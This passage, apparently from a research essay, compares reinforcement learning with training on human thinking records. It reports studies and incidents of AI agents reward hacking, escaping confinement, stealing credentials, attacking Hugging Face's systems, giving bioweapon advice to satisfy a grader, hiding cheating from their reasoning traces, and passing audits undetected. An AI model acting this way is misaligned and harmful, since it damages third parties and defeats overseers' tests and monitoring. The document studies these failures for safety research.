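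The low figure for the easier task also assumes that the model decides afresh each time whether to tamper. Suppose instead that the starting model is a mixture of 1,000 writers, 999 who never tamper and one who always does, and that training favours those who pass. An honest writer passes 2% of the time and the tamperer always passes, so each task multiplies the odds in favour of the tamperer by 50. The tamperer's share is about 5% after one task, 71% after two and 99% after three. Real models are not mixtures like this, but their habits do carry over from one task to the next, and a reward can strengthen a habit much faster than the single-task calculation implies.

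The formula doesn't describe what happens on tasks outside training. It treats each task's distribution as separate, but a network uses the same parameters for all of them. Rewarding a model for tampering with tests might affect only how it handles tests, or might also change how it treats a colleague or a monitor.

### Ruthlessness and dilution

Steven Byrnes, who credits imitation with most of what language models can do now, argued in 2026 that reward-driven systems will be ruthless by default once they become much more capable. He knows of only two workable ways to build an AI that does impressive things. It can copy people, or it can search for actions that bring about some outcome, as reinforcement learning and planning do. An AI that copies people picks up their scruples along with their skills, but one that searches for outcomes has only the scruples somebody builds into its objective,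 and it exploits whatever the objective leaves out. If the objective is to keep the user happy, forcibly drugging the user counts as a solution. If lying is penalized, the AI can avoid the penalty by lying without getting caught.

Byrnes makes this prediction about systems that can make scientific progress on their own for a very long time, not about today's language models. He imagines sealing AI systems in a box for the equivalent of thousands of years and opening it to find whole new sciences. No human text could cover those sciences in advance, so the systems would have to keep updating their own parameters, and something would have to determine which new ideas to keep. He argues that only success against an objective could determine this without errors piling up. Over time, human text would account for less and less of the systems' behaviour, and they would gradually lose the decency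 they had learned from it. He doubts that language models can make this kind of progress, but if they can, he expects the same result.

Readers objected that people learn from outcomes too, and most are not ruthless. Byrnes answered that evolution gave people unusual innate rewards, including social instincts, and that nobody knows how to write an equivalent for a machine, although he thinks a solution probably exists. One reader doubted that the solution has to be so specific, arguing that people evolved under pressure to seem like good allies, which made most of them fairly good ones. Developers can apply similar pressure, with the advantage of being able to watch everything the system does. If chances to cheat are rare and the punishment is heavy, following the rules may earn more reward than looking for exceptions. Byrnes replied that keeping up a deception is easy for anyone who feels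 no strain in lying, and that a capable system would work out when somebody was watching.

Others proposed that developers keep training the model's character while it learns. One reader thought this would more likely than not keep models decent, but was less confident about systems far beyond human ability. Byrnes objects that such training depends on human text. A model that writes a promise to be honest tends to be honest afterward because people who write such promises usually keep them. If everybody who made the promise then lied, the same training would produce a liar. The further a model moves from human text, the less reason there is to expect character training to work. He doesn't think an unchanging AI judge would solve this, because a model trained strongly against the judge would learn to fool it, and weak training could not reverse a large drift.

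This argument is hard to settle because, as Byrnes admits, nobody has described the system in the box in any detail. He is right that a reward for results includes only the scruples somebody can score. But his choice between imitation and the pursuit of outcomes seems too stark. One reader suggested that people often interpret new experiences through values they already hold, and notice when success at a smaller goal conflicts with those values. A model that started with human-like values might do the same, although nobody has shown that it would keep doing so under heavy training.

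For current models, the danger may be that reinforcement learning makes rare bad behaviors common, rather than that it dilutes what the models learned from people. By Byrnes's own count, reinforcement learning supplies a tiny share of the information in a language model, so most of what the model learned from people should still be there. But about ten bits of selection are enough to turn something a model does once in 1,000 attempts into something it usually does. A model could therefore keep nearly everything it learned from people and still cheat on most of the tasks where cheating had been rewarded.

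### Cheating that spreads

In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that a language model that learned reward hacking in the company's real programming environments also misbehaved on unrelated tests. Researchers call this *emergent misalignment*. One countermeasure was *inoculation prompting*, in which the training instructions present reward hacking as acceptable. The model still learns to cheat, but its behaviour elsewhere changes less.

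The mixture of 1,000 writers shows why this could work. If the instructions forbid tampering, only the one bad writer tampers, so every reward for tampering favours that writer. If the instructions permit it, the honest writers can tamper too, and passing no longer distinguishes them from the bad one.

Outsiders could not check the result on Anthropic's own models. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) repeated the experiment at the UK's AI Security Institute with four open models of 7 to 120 billion parameters, and reported it in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*. They used hard programming problems and left three ways to cheat, such as making the program exit with a success code before the tests could fail it. In one version, the prompt described the cheats and told the model not to use them. All four models still learned to cheat under most of the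 penalty strengths. In another version, the prompt didn't mention the cheats, but the models had first trained on about 70,000 invented news articles, blog posts and other documents that described them. The two Olmo models then learned to cheat, but the two GPT-OSS models from OpenAI did not.

The researchers measured how often the models gave misaligned answers on four sets of tests, and also gave each model an overall misalignment score. These are the overall scores of the Olmo models that had read the documents, with their rates on the set where they did worst or tied for worst:

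| Model and run | Overall misalignment score | Set called "Frame Colleague" |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo 7B, first run | 12.8% | 65% |
| Olmo 7B, second run | 10.0% | 39% |
| Olmo 32B, first run | 6.3% | 25% |
| Olmo 32B, second run | 5.7% | 15% |

The misbehaviour was serious in places but uneven, and most of it appeared in one set of tests. Golechha and colleagues also trained control models in the same way with the cheats disabled. The 32-billion-parameter model was clearly worse than its control. The smaller model's control also became slightly misaligned, so the effect of cheating on that model is less certain. In another version, which combined the documents with the prompt, the largest model became significantly less misaligned. The title of a June 2026 post, *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, indicates another exception.

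In two of the four models, training on the documents increased misalignment before any reinforcement learning took place, so part of the effect in those models came from imitation rather than reward. Training on researchers' notebooks could have the same effect, because notebooks from people who study cheating models will be full of descriptions of cheating.

Inoculation prompting gave unclear results in this replication. Golechha and colleagues trained the smallest model with six different instructions, and it learned to cheat under all of them. On two of the test sets, models that had received inoculation prompts showed the highest rates of misalignment, the opposite of the intended effect. This was one small model trained with a KL penalty, so the result doesn't refute Anthropic's, but it suggests that the method may not work everywhere.

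The penalty also had a side effect. In two comparisons, the model with the stronger penalty more often wrote a trace about solving the problem honestly and then cheated without mentioning it. Golechha and colleagues make no firm claim from two comparisons, but the effect is plausible because the penalty applies to every word of the trace. A model may stay closest to its starting point by writing the reasoning it would have written anyway and changing only the few lines that cheat. If so, keeping the text close to an imitator's can make premise 3 less true.

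### A large model trained where cheating works

In *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) ran a test closer to commercial practice. They trained a model the size of Anthropic's Opus models on 80 of the company's real training environments, all of which they knew to be vulnerable to cheating. They think this plausibly resembles a training run at a company that had not worked hard to prevent reward hacking.

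The model learned to cheat. In simulated security tests, it broke out of its confinement, stole credentials and attacked other organisations' systems to get an answer key, even after describing those systems as real. In one simulation, it found notes from an earlier agent that had considered such an attack and stopped for ethical reasons, but it went ahead anyway. To satisfy a grader, it also gave advice on making biological weapons. The checkpoint it was trained from never made an unauthorised attack.

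When the model had no clear grader to satisfy and nothing to gain by misbehaving, it appeared aligned. The researchers found no sign that it tried to preserve itself, sabotage research or seek reward beyond the task at hand. Training seems to have selected for a strong tendency to do whatever earned a score when the model was being graded, without diluting its ordinary good behaviour.

Such a model can easily pass an audit. Qi and colleagues report that it is very hard to tell from normal alignment tests that anything is wrong. Outside the experiment, Anthropic also says in its assessment of cybersecurity incidents that its audits before release had not warned it of misalignment this severe. It has since added tests for such behaviour, including a security exercise with no permitted solution. It also expects reward hacking to become harder to reduce as models improve.

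OpenAI uses the term *reward-seeking* for a model that adjusts its behaviour to what it thinks its grader rewards. It reports that training checkpoints of several frontier models reason explicitly about what the grader will reward. The definition covers both models that value approval for its own sake and models that use approval to protect another goal, such as avoiding modification. The two kinds would behave alike during training but might behave very differently once they no longer needed approval.

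Qi and colleagues call their conclusion tentative, and it should stay tentative for now, because comparing the model before and after training doesn't separate the effect of cheating from the effect of a large amount of reinforcement learning. A better comparison would give a second model the same amount of training on repaired versions of the same 80 environments. But the before-and-after comparison is enough to answer the simplest form of the reply about conditioning. Nobody rewarded the model for attacking outside companies in those simulations. It carried what it had learned into new situations, which the formula for π* doesn't cover.

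### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examined the agents' messages and reasoning traces. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They spent six days at OpenAI and took no payment for the assessment.

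OpenAI had given the agents security exercises, each of which asked for a hidden code that the agent could reach only through a specified weakness in a program. The exercises' creators estimate that 30 to 40% of the programs can't be beaten that way. Agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat and found a channel for communicating with one another, which OpenAI had meant to prevent. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Roughly 95% of the agents involved were copies of an unreleased research model, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol.

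The agents soon worked out how to generate the codes. But they believed that a scorer would read the record of their work and reject any code they had obtained in the wrong way, so they looked for ways to fool it. OpenAI used no such scorer, and the agents could have earned full marks just by submitting the codes. They attacked Hugging Face largely in the hope of learning how this imagined scorer worked.

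The investigators had AI agents look for motives in the traces of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have more than one motive:

| Apparent reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions to the task, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
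| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program they had to beat | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

For about 60% of the agents, the main motive seemed to be understanding or reaching the scorer. These numbers are rough because GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, did the classifying, and Wijk and colleagues did not have time to check its work in detail. They found it generally unreliable and inclined to adopt the point of view of the agent whose trace it was reading. The traces may also omit some of the agents' real reasons, as other models' traces do.

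At first sight, this is what we would expect a reward for results to produce. The agents knew the attack was outside their task. Some had ethical doubts, but these very rarely stopped them. One reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

But many agents shared discoveries that did nothing for their own task, and some ran experiments likely to ruin their own chance of success because the results would help the others. A model that cared only about its own score would not do this. According to one researcher, OpenAI had trained the agents to collaborate in certain cases, which might explain it, but the investigators did not look into this. People also often go along with a group, and the agents may have learned to do so from human text. They may have learned to object from human text too. One agent refused to take part, and another vetoed an email to a dataset's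 owner because it would have been manipulative, which the agent that had proposed the email accepted.

The investigation did not cover how training produced the behaviour, and OpenAI withheld some details of how it had trained the main model. The circumstances were also unusual, with tens of thousands of agents running at once, some for days. Reward hacking is a plausible cause, since the model in the experiment by Qi and colleagues did similar things in simulations based partly on this incident, while its starting checkpoint did not. But the evidence would look much the same whether a model learned both its attacks and its persistence from rewards, or learned the attacks from human writing and only the persistence from rewards.

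The impossible tasks are the extreme case of the tampering example, because the only way to pass them is to cheat. A careful researcher would tell somebody that the task can't be done. The agents made no attempt to alert anyone to the hacking and hardly ever considered doing so. Under a pass-or-fail reward, an honest report that the task is impossible scores zero, like any other failure. Conditioning on passing therefore removes such reports, however often the original imitator would have written them.

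## Using human records together with reinforcement learning

A pass-or-fail reward trains a model not to write "I don't think this task can be done", a sentence that a careful researcher's notebook might well contain. A developer who wants both the researcher's honesty and the skill that reinforcement brings can combine human records with reinforcement learning in four ways. They can train the model on the records first, penalise it during reinforcement learning for straying from them, have people correct the model's own attempts, or keep the records out of training and use them to measure how far the model has moved from them.

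All four assume that a record of someone's thoughts contains something that their behaviour doesn't. Otherwise papers, code and messages would be just as useful.

### What recorded thoughts add

In *ThoughtTrace*, Jin, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption on everyday chatbot users. They recruited 1,058 people online and gave each two ten-minute sessions to get help with a task of their own, such as planning a trip. As they chatted, participants wrote private notes on why they sent each message and what they thought of each reply. Three frontier models then predicted users' next messages, with and without the notes, and another model scored each prediction from 0 to 100 for how closely it matched the real message in meaning. The notes raised the average score from 21.6 to 30.6.

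That is a clear improvement, but on this scale 25 means a vague connection and 50 a partial match. Jin and colleagues also used only examples whose notes a language model had rated at least 4 out of 5 for quality, so a typical note would probably help less. Some notes also come close to stating the next message, such as one user's note that the reply was clearer now but that they would like specific hotels within their budget. Participants could add notes at any time, so they may have written some after sending the message that the notes helped to predict.

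Models had difficulty inferring the notes from the conversation. Their guesses at users' reasons scored 2.93 out of 5 for similarity to the real ones, and their guesses at users' reactions scored 2.54. *Reason-Mediated Behavioral Models for Auditing LLM Social Simulators* (2026) reports a similar result for shoppers. People's own reasons best predicted whether they intended to buy a product, while reasons invented by a language model often made the predictions worse. So recorded thoughts seem to carry extra information, at least for shopping and everyday chat. Researchers also leave a great deal unsaid, but neither study looked at research.

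### Human records first, reinforcement second

*Human records as a starting point* is the most familiar arrangement. *Reasoning Pattern Matters* (2025) describes the usual method, although it argues for doing without the human records. The developer first trains the model to imitate a small set of questions with reasoning and answers, typically written by experts. The developer then switches to a larger set of questions with answers only and rewards correct results. For DeepSeek-R1, a model wrote the reasoning in the small first set and people edited it.

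Premise 1 still holds under this arrangement, because the developer can choose whose records to use. It also supports premises 2 and 3 at first, but does nothing to keep them true once reinforcement learning begins. Early imitation can have a lasting effect, though, as it did on the small model in Yu and colleagues' experiment.

In *MIMESIS*, Phan, Huynh and colleagues (2026) applied the whole sequence to records of real people's thoughts to build a simulated user for training AI agents. They first trained a model to write the human side of conversations, then used the ThoughtTrace notes to teach it to reason privately before each message, and finally applied reinforcement learning. On one benchmark, an agent running on GPT-5.5 completed 63.6% of its tasks with real users. It completed 82 to 84% when ordinary frontier models played the user, apparently because those models were too cooperative.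 With simulators built for the purpose, its success rate was within about 10 percentage points of its rate with real users.

But Phan and colleagues rewarded their model largely for behaving like a person, whereas a research assistant would earn rewards for results. In *Learning Next Action Predictors from Human-Computer Interaction*, Shaikh, Teutschbein and colleagues (2026) also rewarded likeness to people. They recorded 20 people's phone use for a month, about 1,800 hours of screen time, and had a model reason about what each person would do next. The model earned rewards for reasoning that led to predictions close to what the person then did. It scored 79% higher than a model trained by imitation alone, though only 17.1% of its predictions earned at least half the maximum score.

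Reinforcement learning therefore doesn't have to make a model less like people. A developer could reward a model for predicting a researcher's next experiment, which would support premise 2. This reward would do little for premise 3, because the model would still invent the reasoning behind its predictions. It would also limit premise 4, because the model would lose reward whenever it proposed a better experiment than the researcher's.

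### A penalty for straying from people

To apply a *penalty towards human records*, the developer trains one copy of the model on process records and freezes it. The developer then trains a second copy by reinforcement learning, using the KL penalty from the previous section with the frozen copy as π₀.

The penalty can suppress harmless differences in style while leaving room for a brief but serious departure. If the reward is 1 and the penalty strength β is 0.1, the reward for a successful trace can offset about 10 nats of divergence. Over 10,000 tokens, that is a thousandth of a nat per token, so slightly different phrasing throughout the trace could reach the limit. A single decision to tamper with the tests adds only 6.9 nats if the frozen copy would make it once in 1,000 attempts. Golechha and colleagues saw something like this when their more heavily penalised models wrote about solving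 a problem honestly and then cheated.

Human records would help most by making the frozen copy less likely to cheat in the first place, but some of the base model's habits would probably survive training on the records.

This arrangement keeps a weak form of premise 2, and it protects the human wording of the steps better than the decisions in them. It also reduces the model's competence. Goel and colleagues' planning model did better without a penalty for diverging from its starting model. Goel's and Golechha's groups both penalised divergence from ordinary starting models, so their results are only indirect evidence about a model trained on human records.

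### Correcting the model's own attempts

With *human corrections*, a researcher follows the model's attempt as it works, stops it at a bad step and writes a better one. The developer then trains the model to produce the researcher's step as a continuation of its own work up to that point. Suppose the model's probe scores 98% and the model begins to write up the result. The researcher replaces the next sentence with "far too good, so something was leaking", and the model continues from there.

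A model could learn the same sentence from a notebook, but only for situations that researchers get into, whereas corrections cover the situations the model gets into, including those caused by its own mistakes. That makes this the best of the four arrangements for premise 2. It also supports premise 3, but only at the steps where someone intervened, and people can correct only the mistakes they notice.

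Developers also have to decide whether to keep a researcher's hints in the transcripts they use for training. One of Byrnes's readers described companies deleting the hints before training, which makes it look as if the model had suspected the leak unaided. Keeping the hints and marking them as the researcher's would preserve an accurate record, and the developer could still train the model to write that step itself.

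The second experiment by Jin and colleagues comes fairly close to this arrangement. They had GPT-5.4 rewrite 1,000 replies that users had privately disliked, to address the complaint in each user's note. They then trained Qwen3.5-4B, a small model, to prefer the new replies. Its win rate on Arena-Hard, a test of how well models follow instructions, rose from 24.6% to 47.9%.

Much of that gain may have come from GPT-5.4's writing. When users' ordinary follow-up messages guided the rewriting instead, the win rate reached 44.0% with 450 examples, and 41.8% with 1,000 examples from an older dataset. The notes seem to have added about 4 to 6 points, partly because they revealed more than twice as many disliked replies as the messages did. The users only said what was wrong, and a larger model decided how to fix it, so they contributed much less than a researcher who writes the next step.

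Phan and colleagues took people out of the process altogether. Their simulated user writes a private thought about each of the agent's replies, and a "coach" turns the thought into brief advice. A copy of the agent that has read the advice then scores every token of the reply, and the agent learns from those scores. This improved the agent's results with all nine simulated users tested. The method makes detailed feedback easy to produce, but that feedback is two steps removed from real people's thoughts. If developers simulated researchers' corrections like this, premise 2 would depend on how good the simulation was.

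### Human records as a yardstick

The last arrangement uses *records held back from training*. The developer measures the model's average loss on them before and after reinforcement learning. The researchers' own unpredictability, which keeps anyone from reading the divergence off a single loss, is the same in both measurements, so it cancels out:

loss after − loss before = KL(P‖Q after) − KL(P‖Q before)

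Here P is the researchers' distribution and Q is the model's. Apart from sampling error, the change in loss equals the change in divergence. Measuring this change tests premise 2 directly, though it doesn't make a model safer. It also tests part of premise 3, because the records include the steps of the work.

In *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) collected transcripts of psychology experiments with 208,021 participants, who gave nearly 26 million responses. They compared how much probability base models and their further-trained versions gave to each response. On average, reasoning models predicted people's responses 0.14 standard deviations worse than their base models did, and models trained to follow instructions predicted them 0.11 worse. These effects are small, but they appeared in almost every comparison and were largest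 in experiments on reasoning and language. In Alibaba's Qwen family, the gap for instruction-following models grew from 0.02 to 0.16 over four generations, even though the base models became better at predicting people.

The comparison doesn't isolate reinforcement learning, because developers also use imitation to turn a base model into a reasoning model. The responses were also very different from research, such as pressing a key to say whether a word exists. Binz and colleagues also tested Centaur, a model trained on some of the human data. It predicted people's responses 0.28 standard deviations better on experiments it had not seen, so training can also make a model more like people.

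A rise in loss may partly reflect overconfidence, which outcome rewards also increase. *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* (2026) explains that a reward for correct answers hardly distinguishes a model that gives the right answer 1% of the time from one that never gives it. The loss, however, is 4.6 nats in the first case and infinite in the second. A model's loss could therefore rise a lot just because the model became more certain of its usual choices. Binz and colleagues checked whether each model's most likely response still matched people's. It matched less often after training, so overconfidence doesn't fully explain the rise in loss.

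Developers should also measure the loss separately on attempts that worked and attempts that failed. A model rewarded for success will assign failed attempts a lower probability, even if it has changed in no other way.

More seriously, the yardstick measures how well the model still predicts what researchers do, and it barely registers things that only the model does. A new 1% chance of doing something terrible would add only about 0.01 nats to the loss for a whole session, far too little to detect in thousands of words. To catch such behaviour, researchers would have to read samples of the model's own work and mark any step that none of them would take.

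### When the demonstrator is a model

Distillation is a hard case for the safety argument. Suppose a developer trains a model only to imitate a reasoning model's traces and never rewards it for results. This model is formally an imitator, and the imitation bound holds for it with the teacher's distribution as P.

But premise 1 was about people. Cohen and Hutter's defence of imitation relies on human history and motives, and a reasoning model has no comparable history. A model that accurately imitated the reward-seeking model Anthropic trained would also attack other organisations' systems.

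Distillation still has two advantages. The student never searches for ways to earn a reward, so it has less opportunity to discover new ways to cheat. The teacher also stays fixed, so the developer can examine it at length before copying it. But the trust then comes from that examination, not from any likeness to careful people.

Filtering the teacher's traces can make tampering more or less common in the student's training set. Suppose the teacher solves 20% of tasks honestly and passes another 1% by tampering. If the developer keeps every trace that passes, tampered traces make up 4.8% of the training set, nearly five times the teacher's rate. If a second filter removes nine in ten of the tampered traces, the share falls to 0.5%. Good filtering can make the student better behaved than its teacher, but only with respect to the kinds of misbehavior the developer thought to check for.

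Rewriting the traces to read like human work helps less, because an editor can change "we" to "I" and add a few doubts while leaving every decision as it was. Models also don't sound much like people even when that is the aim. *Large Language Models as Students Who Think Aloud* (2026) compared GPT-4.1 with chemistry students thinking aloud and found the model too coherent, wordy and confident.

*IdeaTrail* (Guo, 2026) imitates human research records more thoroughly. Guo started with papers and proposals that people had selected and had one model write a process that could have led to each, including searches, reading and rejected ideas. A second model, which had the full context, checked that the steps looked natural, came in a sensible order and did not reveal the outcome early. The resulting 1,170 records may well teach useful skills, but they support premise 3 only if the invented processes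 resemble the ones the researchers followed. Someone could check this by comparing a sample with the researchers' own notebooks.

Filtering and rewriting restore the safety argument only to the extent that people make the decisions. If a researcher replaced every step in a trace that they would not have taken, the result would be close to a human record. This might take less time than recording original research, because judging a step is usually faster than thinking of it. But reviewers may accept a plausible step that they would never have chosen.

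Developers will be tempted to skip this work because machine records are plentiful. *Scientist World* (2026) describes about 6,400 hours of research by AI systems, with the full history of every attempt. An average attempt includes 25 experiments, 6 revisions of the method and 3.7 revisions of the idea. The forum post on alignment data called for human researchers to save almost exactly this kind of record of their own work.

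### Recent records of people at work

Recent human datasets are much smaller. *ScholaWrite* (Le, Wang and colleagues, 2025) recorded the keystrokes of ten graduate students as they wrote five computer science papers over four months. The students made about 61,500 edits, adding roughly 119,000 words and deleting 63,000. Annotators labelled each edit with one of 15 purposes. More than half of the edits produced new text, and 7% recorded new ideas. Models trained on this data got better at predicting what a writer would do next and moved between planning, writing and revising more like people do, though their text was still worse.

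Keystrokes preserve the drafts and deletions that a finished paper leaves out, but not the reasons for them, so the annotators had to infer the purpose of each edit. Much of the research was presumably also finished before the students began writing.

*CrowdMath* (Muckatira, Geneson and colleagues, 2026) uses discussions from an online programme in which school and university students work with mentors on unsolved mathematics problems. It traces 164 results from the original problem to a proof, and labels the posts that made progress, asked useful questions, contained serious errors or pointed them out. The discussions show real research in progress, but the paper includes only problems that somebody solved. About half of the traces contain a single contributing post, and only 16 include a mistaken proof.

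Six frontier models predicted the next post in these discussions with 83 to 88% accuracy. When they had to identify what a post contributed, such as partial progress or a completed result, the best model scored 0.42 on a scale where 1 is perfect. A model can apparently predict how a discussion continues without identifying which step mattered, so a good score on a test based on human records would not prove that it had learned the researchers' judgement.

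### What the records would cost

Suppose 100 researchers each think aloud for 1,000 hours, a little over half a working year. They would produce at most 900 million words, if they talked at 150 words a minute without a pause. If they spoke for a third of the time, the total would be 300 million.

Even 900 million words, or about 1.2 billion tokens, would be less than 0.01% of the text that trained DeepSeek's base model, but over a quarter of the size of the dataset DeepSeek used for distillation. A dataset this large could probably change how a model works, even though it couldn't outweigh the rest of the model's training data.

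The cost depends on whether the developer pays for all of the researchers' time or only for the extra time it takes them to narrate their work. The table assumes $100 an hour and uses Neel Nanda's estimate that narrating makes work take 10 to 20% longer. MIRI's prices for the Visible Thoughts Project provide a comparison.

| What the developer pays for | Words | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| All of the researchers' time | Up to 900 million | $10 million |
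| Only the time lost to narrating | Up to 900 million | $0.9 to $1.7 million |
| Writing at MIRI's first price, $20,000 per run | 900 million | $60 million |
| Writing at MIRI's later price, $10,000 per run | 900 million | $30 million |
| A yardstick of 225 one-hour sessions | About 700,000 | $22,500 |

Speech is cheaper mainly because it is fast. MIRI's estimate implies that its writers produce about 900 words an hour. But those writers had to make their thoughts clear to an outsider, while people talking to themselves say things like "no, the other one", which an outsider may not follow. The estimates also leave out transcription and privacy checks, and leading AI researchers earn far more than $100 an hour. Paying for all of their time at $500 an hour would cost $50 million, which is still a small fraction of what Byrnes thinks each leading company spends on data every year.

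The yardstick needs much less data because it only has to detect an average change. Suppose reinforcement learning raises the loss by an average of 0.01 nats per word, and that the change varies between sessions with a standard deviation of 0.05. With 225 sessions, the standard error is 0.05/√225, or about 0.003 nats, so the rise would be clearly detectable. These figures are invented, and a trial run would give better ones. Sessions by the same person are likely to be similar, so 45 researchers giving five hours each would be better than one researcher giving 225.

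An academic group could manage a project of this size. Li and colleagues recorded 236 people thinking aloud and collected around 440,000 words, with a median of 326 words per transcript. A benchmark for research would need experts instead of volunteers from the general public. Its owners would have to keep it secret and regularly add new sessions, because later models will have been trained on text about the results of the old ones.

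### Privacy and the effect of being recorded

A thousand hours of a researcher's speech would include unpublished ideas, private matters and frank opinions of colleagues. Even names are hard to remove completely. The forum that supplied the CrowdMath data had replaced usernames with codes and deleted exact times, but Muckatira and colleagues still found names in the posts and had to search the text again. *Inducing Task Models from Computer-Use Traces* (2026) advises developers to consider removing private material from screenshots and keystrokes before processing them, but leaves open how this would affect the quality of the results. Some of the private material is also part of the reasoning. For example, "I don't trust this number, because their last three papers had bugs" is a good reason to repeat an experiment, but few people would want it in a training set.

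People may also think differently when they know someone will read their thoughts. Jin and colleagues describe their notes as "thoughts-as-reported" rather than "thoughts-as-occurred", because participants may settle on clearer intentions that are easier to write down. Wurgaft and colleagues' recordings suggest that thinking aloud changes little in a two-minute number puzzle, but half a year of recording by an employer could change more. A researcher might stop trying long shots that would look foolish, or invent a respectable reason for an experiment they ran because they were stubborn.

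For premise 1, this could be an advantage, since a model that copies people on their best behaviour may behave better than one that copies their usual behaviour. But the records would leave out some of the false starts and doubtful hunches that make them more useful than papers. Recording people's screens in the background, as Shaikh and colleagues did, takes no effort from them and probably affects them less, but it shows only what they did.
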